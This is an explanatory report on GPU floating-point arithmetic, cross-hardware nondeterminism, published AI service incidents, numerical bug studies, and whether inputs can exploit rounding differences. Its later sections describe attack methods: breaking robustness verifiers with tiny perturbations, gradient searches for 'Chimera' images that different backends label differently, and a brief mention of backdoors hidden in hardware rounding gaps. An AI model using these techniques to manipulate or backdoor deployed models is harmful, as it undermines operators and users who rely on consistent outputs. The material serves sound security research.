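# Hardware faults and floating-point anomalies in GPUs: can model inputs trigger them, and are they a real attack surface?

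## How does an input become GPU arithmetic, and where can it go wrong?

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out thousands of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, and most AI models run on them or on similar accelerators. A language model uses billions of multiplications and additions on such a chip to answer a question. The results are approximate because the chip stores each number with a limited number of digits. The software that organises the arithmetic has bugs. Chips and memory also occasionally fail physically and produce a wrong value, sometimes without an error message.

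For most users these failures are a reliability problem, but they become a security problem if someone can cause them on purpose. An attacker with access to the model's weights, the compiler or the GPU has fairly obvious ways to try. It is much less clear whether someone who can only send the model a prompt or an image could do it. That depends on how much their choice of input controls the arithmetic the GPU performs.

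### From prompt to output

A prompt first reaches the serving software, which receives requests, groups them and runs the model on them. One popular open-source example is vLLM, and Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through its code as of August 2025. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The request then waits in a queue. At each step, a scheduler selects the requests to run next, and the software joins their tokens end to end in one batch. A long prompt may be processed in several chunks. If an earlier request began with the same text, the software can reuse the stored results for that text instead of recomputing them. The arithmetic used to produce an answer therefore depends partly on other users' requests.

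The serving software copies the token numbers from main memory to the GPU and calls the framework, the library (usually PyTorch) that developers use to define a model as a series of operations. The framework looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. According to the AI infrastructure company Modular, a typical layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token separately. Both steps consist largely of matrix multiplications, many of them by the model's weights, the numbers set during training. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving software picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, then converts it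 to text and starts another pass for the next token.

For common operations like matrix multiplication, the framework calls a library such as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's collection of linear-algebra routines, which contains many GPU kernels (programs that run on the GPU) for the same operation. For other operations, a compiler generates a kernel. A further translation step produces machine instructions for the particular chip. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that on Blackwell GPUs, a single matrix-multiply instruction in NVIDIA's intermediate language becomes different machine instructions depending on the number format. The driver, which the operating system uses to control the GPU, loads the kernels and allocates memory for them. The chip reads weights and inputs from that memory and does the arithmetic on either general-purpose cores or tensor cores, which multiply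 whole blocks of a matrix at once. The library, compiler and device together are called the backend.

The prompt contributes little at the bottom of this stack. Its wording determines the values the kernels operate on. Its length helps determine the shapes of the matrices, which in turn help determine which kernels run. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the weights, the wording also affects which weights are used. An ordinary prompt does not specify a kernel, an instruction or a memory location.

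### How a GPU stores a number

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 1.significand × 2^(exponent − bias),

where the bias is a constant that lets the stored exponent stand for negative powers as well. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, part of the guide to its CUDA programming platform, works through the case of −192, which is −1 × 1.5 × 2^7. More exponent bits give a wider range between the smallest and largest numbers. More significand bits give finer precision. Since the significand has a fixed length, a number like 2/3 or 0.01 has no exact binary form, and the machine stores the nearest number it has.

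Formats differ in how they divide their bits between range and precision. The 32-bit format fp32 was long the standard for this kind of work. Two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, use half the memory. bf16 keeps the range of fp32, while fp16 has a smaller range but more precision than bf16. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and significand bits. It recommends E4M3 for weights and the values that pass between layers, and E5M2 for the gradients used in training.

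| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Largest finite value | Gap just above 1 | Has infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00000012 | yes |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 | yes |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.008 | yes |
| fp8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | no |
| fp8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | yes |

A ceiling of 448 is low for a neural network, so before converting each block of numbers to fp8, software multiplies it by a scaling factor that brings its largest entry near the ceiling. Any entry that still exceeds the ceiling becomes 448, and the software divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted nearly everything in a 1.3-billion-parameter model to E4M3 without a separate factor for each block, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 10.19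 to 12.59, even at the standard exponent bias.

Small formats are now common in deployment. The models in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), including versions of Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, ran with weights in fp8 or in NVIDIA's 4-bit format NVFP4. Operators have good reason to use these formats. Across the 28 matched pairs in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), moving from bf16 to fp8 weights saved about a quarter of the energy and changed the benchmark score by a median of −0.15 points. But an average over benchmark questions is weak evidence about an input that someone has chosen for its numerical effect.

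The gap between two neighbouring floating-point numbers is called the unit in the last place, or ULP, and it grows with the size of the number. In fp32, for example, 1 and 1.0000001 are one ULP apart, and so are 10,000,000 and 10,000,001 (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*). Counting an error in ULPs therefore measures it against the smallest step the format allows at that size.

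Floating-point formats also reserve some bit patterns for the exceptional values infinity and NaN ("not a number"). A result that exceeds the format's range overflows to infinity, and an operation with no defined answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity, gives NaN. Arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. Testing whether a NaN is equal to, greater than or less than any value, including itself, always gives false.

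### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) even when every operation follows IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. In fp32, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Near 100 million, the ULP, or gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers, is 8, so the machine rounds the intermediate result −99,999,999 to −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost before the last addition.

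This matters for AI because each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, often with thousands of terms, and kernel writers can group the terms however they like. In a white paper on floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA describes three ways to compute such a sum with only four terms. A kernel can work through the terms in sequence, use a fused instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two, or sum the two halves separately and then combine them. All three methods conform to the standard, but they can give different answers. Möller and colleagues point out that BLAS, the specification that linear-algebra libraries follow, defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but not the order of the steps.

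A small published example shows the effect on real chips. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, took a 100×100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01 and computed its squared norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries. There are 10,000 entries and each square is 0.0001, so the answer should be exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994. An H100, from the next generation of data-centre GPUs, returned 0.99999905. Just below 1 the fp32 gap is about 0.00000006, which puts the A100 one ULP low and the H100 sixteen. Neither chip is defective. The program multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and adds up the diagonal, and because the two GPUs have different hardware features, the software selects a different multiplication kernel for each. The kernels group the intermediate sums differently and so the roundings fall in different places. (The same paper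 goes on to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen condition sets off, in gaps of this kind.)

Libraries choose kernels for speed. A kernel cuts the matrices into tiles that suit the chip's memory, and if that would leave some cores idle, it also splits each long sum across several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. The best tile size and the best split depend on the GPU and on the shape of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used cuBLAS to run seven fp32 matrix multiplications with bit-identical inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The A100 and L40S disagreed on all seven. Wherever two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output entries differed, by at most about five parts per million of the output's scale. Where two GPUs agreed, cuBLAS had happened to pick the same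 kernel for both.

Some kernels come from automatic tuning, where software times many candidates on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on the three GPUs, it produced the same configuration on all of them for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the result for 1 of the 9, because two candidates were almost equally fast. They then wrote kernels in which the shape alone determines the order of addition, using only instructions that follow IEEE 754 exactly. These kernels gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs in all seven cases. This is good evidence that the earlier disagreements came from the order of the sums and the arithmetic of the tensor cores, not from faulty chips.

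Choosing a particular kernel does not determine how the tensor cores add numbers internally. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered several generations of tensor cores by feeding them sums whose results reveal which numbers are added together. For fp16 inputs, the A100's generation adds the first eight products to the running total, then adds the remaining eight. The H100's generation adds all sixteen products and the running total at once, and keeps 25 bits of significand instead of 24. Both truncate extra digits instead of rounding to nearest. Their model of this behaviour, run on an ordinary processor, reproduced 100,000 random block multiplications bit for bit, so the arithmetic follows consistent rules even though NVIDIA does not document them.

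It can still be hard to tell which layer of the stack caused a discrepancy. Badash and colleagues open with a four-term fp16 sum whose true value is 0.002. An A100 gives 0.0020 and an L40S gives 0. But they also found that the two GPUs' tensor cores follow the same structure, so the difference more likely comes from the kernels.

According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA promises at least fp32 precision for the instruction that sums fp8 products on one Blackwell card, states something between fp16 and fp32 for the H100's generation, and gives no figure for the B200 and B300. Even multiplications labeled "fp32" can be less precise than the label suggests. Cooper and colleagues note that modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run them in a format called TF32, which first rounds the inputs to 10 significand bits, unless somebody turns TF32 off in every layer of software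 that might turn it on.

A GPU can still repeat a calculation exactly. In a test from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thousand repetitions of one bf16 multiplication on one GPU gave identical bits each time. A user's result changes because the batch changes. The same article compares a matrix row multiplied alone with the same row multiplied as part of a 2,048-row batch, and the largest difference is 1,669. The difference is this large because the test uses entries with magnitudes up to 1,000, so the running sums reach about a billion before mostly cancelling, which is where rounding does the most damage. The mechanism applies beyond this test, since a larger batch calls for a different kernel or a different split. *LLM-42* (2026) also lists order-sensitive sums in attention, in the normalisation steps between layers and in the communication between GPUs.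 NVIDIA warns in the documentation for one of its linear-algebra libraries that the same function with the same inputs may not give identical bits on a different GPU architecture or with a different number of threads.

### Four kinds of failure

The disagreements described so far are rounding differences. In a sense nothing has failed, because two valid computations of the same formula can differ slightly. The difference reaches the user only if it grows through the layers or if the two best-scoring answers are so nearly tied that a tiny shift swaps them.

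Arithmetic that follows the rules can also produce exceptional values (infinity and NaN), and one NaN in a sum makes the whole sum NaN. NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no status flag for overflow, so a program continues unless its software checks for the bad value. Backends can also differ on whether an exceptional value appears. In the test vectors of *Golden Ruler* (2026), converting 1,000 to E4M3 gives 448 under one group of implementations' convention and NaN under another's, and the specification permits both. The position of large terms in a sum can also matter. Badash and colleagues found that the A100's tensor cores can return the right answer even when an intermediate total exceeds the fp32 range, provided the final result fits.

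A software bug is a mistake in a program. For example, a kernel may read past the end of an array, a compiler may reorder steps whose order matters, or serving software may give one request the stored results of another. The effects can range from changing the sixth digit of a score to crashing the server or giving an attacker control of it. Bugs depend on unusual inputs more than other kinds of failure do, because a prompt of unusual length or an image with unusual dimensions can reach code that developers seldom test.

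A hardware fault is a physical problem, such as a circuit that was defective when made or has worn out with age, or a memory cell that has lost the charge representing its bit. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data in memory, can correct or detect many flipped bits, but it does not check whether the result of a multiplication is correct. A wrong value that no check detects is called silent data corruption. A hardware fault usually affects one particular chip, unlike a software bug, which is present on every machine that runs the software.

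The four can look alike from the outside, and unrelated causes can look like them too. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template of the Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date. When a series of test runs continued past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% more of the answers diverged in what looked like hardware nondeterminism. They had to use the same date in every run to remove this effect.

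### What each attacker controls

An attacker's position in the stack determines which of these failures they can cause. An attacker who supplies part of the stack can alter the compiler, the driver, a library or the chip. This gives them control of the instructions themselves, so they can make the machine compute something other than what the model specifies, regardless of the weights and prompt.

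An attacker who supplies the model can alter its weights before the victim deploys it. In the threat model of Möller and colleagues, this attacker could be the model's provider, someone who tampers with the supply chain, or someone who uploads a doctored copy to a public site such as Hugging Face. The attacker does not choose the kernels but knows roughly which hardware the victim uses, and can shape the weights so that even an ordinary input of their choosing produces a near-tie.

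A co-tenant attacker runs programs on the same GPU as the victim, for instance when a cloud provider splits one GPU among several customers. The attacker chooses which instructions its programs run and how they access memory, but does not control the victim's weights or prompts. Rowhammer requires this kind of control over memory access because it flips bits by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

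That leaves the input-only attacker, who can only send inputs to the model. They choose the tokens or pixels, the length and number of inputs, and when to send them. They cannot directly control memory addresses, instructions, number formats or kernels. On a busy service, they can influence the batch size by sending more traffic but cannot set it. If the model's weights are public and the backend is common, they can still learn how the system behaves by testing inputs on an identical machine for as long as they like.

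Such an attacker cannot even choose the input numbers freely. Möller and colleagues stress that real inputs form a small discrete set within the space of floating-point numbers. A pixel in an ordinary image has 256 levels per colour. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, one level is about 0.004, some 65,000 times the fp32 gap just below 1. An attacker who wants to move a value by a single ULP therefore cannot do it at the input and has to find a combination of coarse changes that produces the small one later in the computation. Text is more restrictive still, because the developer fixes each token's embedding in advance and the attacker can only choose which of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens to send, and in what order.

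## Which numerical failures have real AI systems suffered?

AI companies seldom publish the details of a numerical failure. Companies have explained three cases: several hours of nonsense from ChatGPT in February 2024, a bug during the training of GPT-4.5, and two bugs that disrupted Claude's choice of words in August and September 2025. Each company traced the trouble to its own changes or to a software library it used. The cases still give some idea of how such failures start in practice and how much the content of an input contributed to them.

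### Nonsense from ChatGPT

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering some users with nonsensical strings of words. The incident log in OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) starts at 11:40 pm, when the company was already investigating reports of odd answers. Engineers identified the problem seven minutes later, and ChatGPT was back to normal at 7:14 the next morning, so the incident lasted at least seven and a half hours. OpenAI did not publish the share of traffic affected.

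The cause was an optimisation that OpenAI had just introduced, which made the GPU kernels that run the trained model return incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. A language model picks each token by its number in the vocabulary, so a slightly wrong number means a different word. That word becomes part of the text the model continues, so a few bad choices can ruin a whole answer.

OpenAI does not say whether "configuration" means the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work or a software setting. In any of these cases, the fault depended mainly on which machine received the request. OpenAI's explanation does not mention the content of prompts. Some prompts may still have been more prone to the fault than others, but a user who wanted to cause it would first have needed to reach an affected machine.

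### A summation bug in GPT-4.5's training

OpenAI described the second case in a recorded conversation with three of the people who built GPT-4.5, a large language model released in February 2025. During training, the team saw several kinds of failure that seemed unrelated. One was a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described it as very easy to dismiss.

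The team voted on the likely cause. The correct answer got the fewest votes, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the recording. The cause was a bug in the PyTorch function that sums a list of numbers, one of the simplest operations in the library. An engineer reading the code noticed an unlikely path that most PyTorch users would never reach but that OpenAI's run did. After the team fixed the bug, the other outstanding failures also stopped.

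The low vote makes sense because OpenAI's team used its own kernels for most of the work and fell back on PyTorch's standard operations only in corner cases where speed mattered little. The new, complicated in-house code seemed a more likely source of the problem.

The torch.sum bug was probably a memory error rather than a rounding error. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes an incorrect memory access in the function that occurred only with specific data distributions and code paths. This would explain the variety of symptoms, because a program that reads from the wrong location may crash if it isn't allowed to use that location, but otherwise continues with a wrong number that causes problems elsewhere. The article is a company blog post written with the help of AI and based on the same recording, so it is fairly weak evidence for the exact mechanism.

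If that account is right, this is the one of the three cases where the data most clearly helped to cause the failure. It was training data, and it had passed through many layers of computation before it reached the faulty function. OpenAI hit the bug because a run of that size performs so many sums that even a very rare condition comes up regularly. Someone who already knew the condition would not need that many sums, but they would need a way to get the right numbers to the faulty function, and a chatbot user has very little control over that.

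### Claude's missing tokens

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, accelerators designed for neural networks). In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs. One was a routing error that, in its worst hour, sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. The other two affected the step that selects the next token. Both occurred on TPUs, so they are evidence about GPUs only by analogy. The analogy is close because GPUs also run models in bf16 and their compilers also rearrange arithmetic for speed.

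The simpler of the two token bugs began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic either token bug affected.

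The other bug has a longer history and involves how Claude chooses tokens. The software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one at random. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents the occasional absurd choice. It requires ranking the tokens, which is awkward in a large model because their probabilities are spread over many chips.

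Claude computes these probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. To save time, XLA, the compiler that translates the model into TPU instructions, may by default run some operations in fp32. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.501. Rounding to bf16 turns this into 0.5, because bf16 has no values between 0.5 and about 0.504. If one operation computes the highest probability in fp32 as 0.501, and the next searches the bf16 values for a token with at least that probability, it finds none. The most likely token is lost even though both operations worked correctly.

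In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token was occasionally missing when the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, was zero. The model should always pick the most probable token at zero temperature. Engineers deployed a workaround for the zero-temperature case.

In August 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to the compiler's default setting, which was working as designed. On August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates), it deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch. It also removed the December workaround because the root cause seemed to be gone.

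The workaround had been hiding a different bug. Claude's software found the most probable tokens with an operation called approximate top-k, which is faster than an exact ranking because it allows mistakes among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. On TPUs, a compiler bug sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, and could make it drop the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

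Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September, about ten days after deploying it. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

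The bug was hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Its behaviour also changed with factors that should have been irrelevant, including which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. This is probably because a compiler optimises neighbouring operations together, so adding a step to inspect a value can change the machine code around it.

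That last observation suggests that the prompt's wording did not determine the failure. Batch size played a part, but a user who sent extra traffic to influence it would have had to guess both the right size and the server's current load.

Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group) did not catch the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few wrong tokens may barely change an already noisy benchmark score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing error grew much worse after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, so users on different platforms were reporting different symptoms at different rates.

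### Evidence from bug reports

Three incidents are too few to show how often the data matters. Public bug reports offer a larger sample, but most concern general-purpose software libraries rather than complete AI services.

Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, collected bug reports posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between January 2020 and June 2024. They searched projects that depend on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, such as cuBLAS. For open-source libraries, such as CuPy, they could also search the libraries' own reports. After filtering, they examined 906 samples by hand and found 397 distinct numerical bugs.

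| Cause | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Data type unsupported or wrongly handled | 143 |
| Mathematical operation missing or wrongly implemented | 94 |
| Infinity or NaN | 48 |
| Rounding or approximation | 34 |
| Conversion between number types | 32 |
| Overflow or underflow | 31 |
| Differences between GPU models | 15 |

The most common kinds of bug are mundane. For instance, a developer passes a 16-bit number to a function that doesn't accept one, and the program stops with an error. Of the bugs, 181 produced an error message, 37 only made a program slow, and 179 (45%) gave a wrong result. In 43 of those 179 cases the result was NaN, which a program can at least test for.

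Some of the wrong results depended on specific values. The data-processing library cuDF converted −72,462.12 to a whole number and returned 13,437, because it did not check whether the conversion was valid. CuPy turned 257 into 1 by storing the result in an 8-bit type, which wraps around to 0 after 255. A third bug appeared at a coordinate of exactly 0.5, where CuPy and the reference library followed different rounding rules. Developers typically exposed such bugs with numbers outside a format's range, integers, floating-point numbers of different precisions or NaN, and often tried values just on either side of a boundary.

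Unlike a chatbot user, a person who calls one of these libraries directly can supply any of those values. The sample is also biased, because Rathnasuriya and colleagues kept only closed reports, most of them with a documented fix. The 45% therefore describes bugs that somebody noticed and dealt with. Wrong results are harder to notice than crashes, so their true share could well be higher.

The same researchers built GPU-NBDetect, a tool that automatically looks for numerical bugs. It changes individual bits of an ordinary input, or adds to the input's exponent or significand, then runs the same function on a GPU and a CPU and compares the results. With 100 inputs for each of 186 functions in four libraries, it reported 226 bugs, and developers confirmed 60 of them.

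The 60 is the safer figure, because a good part of the 226 may be rounding differences and unavoidable overflows that a careful developer should know about, rather than mistakes in the libraries. The tool classed 52 of the 226 as rounding bugs, for disagreements of more than 0.0000001, which is slightly less than one fp32 ULP just above 1. The developers who reviewed the findings noted that the results deviated from the true values but were within the supported ULP range. One of the overflow examples is the hyperbolic cosine of 36,864, which is too large for fp32 or the more precise fp64 on any processor.

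Compiler bugs depend more often on the shape of the data than on its values. Many recent GPU kernels start as tile programs, in which a developer describes operations on blocks of data and a compiler distributes them over the chip's threads and memory. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines 301 compiler bugs from eight projects, including XLA and Triton, a widely used language for GPU kernels. Of these bugs, 175 caused crashes. Another 109 let the program finish but gave an incorrect result. Of those, 55 were classed as numerical anomalies, a separate category from the 23 labelled as silent wrong results.

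These bugs tend to appear when a dimension of the data does not divide evenly into tiles, because the compiler has to generate special code for the leftover entries. If a tile has 32 entries, a developer should test sizes of 31, 32 and 33. Very large sizes can also cause failures. One PyTorch attention kernel failed with a batch of 22,720 and three attention heads because the compiler multiplied the two numbers and got 68,160, more than the 65,535 that CUDA allows in that position. Some bugs depend on a value instead of a size. For example, a Triton operation for finding a maximum mishandled negative zero, which compares as equal to zero but has a different sign bit.

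Someone who can only send inputs is therefore more likely to trigger a failure through their shape than through their values, though the serving software's chunking and batching limit which shapes are possible. A single user could not normally produce a batch anywhere near 22,720.

*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five programs that run language models. Over 35% of the bugs caused no crash but had symptoms such as wrong output or a hang. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program. Their symptoms included gibberish, endless repetition, malformed data and inconsistent answers to identical inputs. About a quarter of the causes were bugs in GPU kernels, and about a fifth were floating-point instability without any logical mistake in the code. More than half were in the serving program's logic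 or in how developers had set up the model. Strange output from a model is therefore only modest evidence of a numerical problem.

### Quirks built into the chips

Some numerical oddities are neither bugs nor physical faults. They belong to the chip's design, and every chip of that model shares them.

The 16-bit matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 accelerators replace subnormal inputs and outputs with zero, according to AMD's *MI200 matrix fused multiply-add (MFMA) behavior specifics*. Subnormal (or denormal) numbers are the very small values between zero and the smallest number that a floating-point format can represent with full precision, which is about 0.00006 in fp16. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) says that replacing these values with zero may keep some models from learning properly in fp16, because training often involves very small gradients.

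For fp16, PyTorch avoids the problem in the backward pass, which computes gradients during training, by converting the numbers to bf16, which has a wider range. By default, it does not do this conversion in the forward pass, the part that runs when a model answers a prompt, so very small fp16 values can become zero on an MI200 but not on another GPU. This affects only matrix multiplications and convolutions, the sliding-window operations common in image models.

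AMD's later MI300 rounds down when it accumulates sums in TF32, the reduced-precision format that software often uses in place of fp32. The rounding errors all go in the same direction, so they add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors would. According to PyTorch, the resulting error is roughly two to three times that on NVIDIA hardware, though still small for typical inputs.

In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of lopsided rounding in the MI300's fp16 and bf16 instructions, but not in its fp8 instructions, where AMD had changed the rounding method. They tested the matrix units of eight NVIDIA and two AMD architectures with chosen sums. To measure precision, they added −1, 1 and a small number, and halved the small number until the sum came out as zero. They confirmed that NVIDIA's H100 generation accumulates fp8 products with reduced precision, found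 the same in the related Ada Lovelace generation, and found higher precision in the newer Blackwell chips.

Their software model, like the one Badash and colleagues built, matched the real hardware bit for bit. They tested it on more than a million random sets of inputs for each instruction. An attacker could therefore study the quirks without owning the GPU, but would still have to find a way to make such a small deviation change an AI model's answer.

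Other quirks come from settings that trade precision for speed. On some GPUs, PyTorch allows intermediate sums to be rounded to 16 bits, which can produce infinity even when the final result would fit. More generally, PyTorch's developers warn that finite inputs near a format's limit may give a finite result on one backend and infinity or NaN on another.

### Did anyone cause these failures on purpose?

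Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions an attacker in its explanation, and the causes they found explain the failures without one. The bug studies are less informative about attackers because their reports come mainly from developers who wanted their software to work. The studies show that particular values and shapes can trigger wrong results, but a report would look much the same whether a developer found the input by accident or an attacker searched for it.

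The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Anthropic took eight days to reverse a change that was putting Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, and longer to deal with the top-k bug. An attacker who caused a few wrong answers in their own sessions would generate far fewer complaints. But even Anthropic's engineers, with full access to the code and the machines, could not reproduce the top-k bug on one of the models they suspected was affected. An outsider would have found such a bug even harder to use, so accidental bugs of this type are rather unreliable for attacks. A bug that depends only on the content or length of an input would be more useful to an attacker.

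## Can an input exploit rounding differences between machines?

Two machines that run the same model on the same input often compute slightly different scores, but the best-scoring answer is usually the same on both. Suppose one machine gives the best answer a score of s₁ and the runner-up s₂, and the other machine, because it rounds differently, gives them s₁ + e₁ and s₂ + e₂. The answer changes only if e₂ − e₁ is larger than the margin s₁ − s₂. An attacker has little control over the rounding differences, which are tiny and irregular. But the margin depends on the input, so the attacker can look for an input that produces a near-tie.

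Some near-ties occur without any attacker. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup (it did not). On an A100, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On an H100 with a different attention kernel, the two answers tied at 50%. On an H100 with different serving software, "Yes" led with 56%. These probabilities correspond to margins of only 0.5, 0 and 0.25 between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The model ran in bf16, in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, a few rounding steps were enough to move the model from 62% "No" to 56% "Yes".

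### Breaking a proof of robustness

An early attack of this kind came from research on verifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer. Verifiers typically treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images where this difference made the verifier's conclusion wrong.

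They first dimmed a natural image until the network's answer only just passed as safe in a verifier called MIPVerify. They used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the answer. They then made random changes of about 0.0000002 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) to small patches of the altered image, and kept those that moved the answer closer to changing. If the answer changed, they had a counterexample to the verifier's supposed proof.

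Jia and Rinard tried this on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on an NVIDIA GPU. They tested each on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The most vulnerable implementation, with 32 of the 82 successes, was Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors than the others. Each implementation needed its own search because its errors followed a different pattern.

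Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a network against slightly larger input changes than the claim covers is not a guaranteed fix, because the gap between the proof and the real computation can be much wider for some networks, especially if the attacker also supplies the network. They suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, so that the software can round away any numerical error.

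The attack works only on systems that accept images as floating-point numbers. Changes of 0.0000002 are far smaller than one brightness level, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would erase them.

### Chimera examples

Möller and colleagues removed this limitation with what they call Chimera examples. A Chimera example is a valid input to which the same model gives a different label on every backend tested. Some of the published images get three different labels on three backends.

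Attacks on image classifiers usually follow a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the score of a chosen label. Searching directly for an image that makes two backends disagree is hard because the difference between them changes too irregularly to have a useful gradient. Möller and colleagues therefore gave each backend a different target label, the correct one for the first and a random wrong one for the second, and moved the image along the average of the two gradients. Because the two gradients oppose each other, the image ends up close to the boundary between the labels, where the backends are most likely to disagree.

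The search also has to produce an image that someone could save and send. At every step, the method rounds the image to the nearest valid 8-bit image, then uses that rounded version to compute the gradients and check for disagreement. It keeps an unrounded copy so that small steps can add up. Computing gradients on the rounded image yielded about 2.2 times as many Chimera examples for CPU backends on CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs.

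The experiments covered five CPU backends (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate) and one GPU backend, NVIDIA's cuBLAS. All ran in fp32 and processed one image at a time. The table gives the share of starting images for which the search succeeded, over all pairs of backends.

| Images | Two CPU backends | cuBLAS and a CPU backend |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
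| CIFAR (small colour photographs) | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | 27–44% | 100% |

Möller and colleagues attribute the jump in the last column to convolutions. The CPU backends appear to share PyTorch's default convolution code and differ only in their code for the network's other layers, while the GPU uses its own convolution code. The FMNIST results support this, because that network has no convolutions and the GPU makes little difference there.

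These figures compare a GPU with a CPU, and two GPUs may agree more closely. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) made valid 8-bit images that received different labels on an RTX 8000 and an H100 with the same versions of CUDA and PyTorch. They could not make such images for an RTX 8000 and an RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation and have similar numbers of tensor cores. So an attacker can make some pairs of GPUs give different results for the same input, but probably not two GPUs of nearly the same design.

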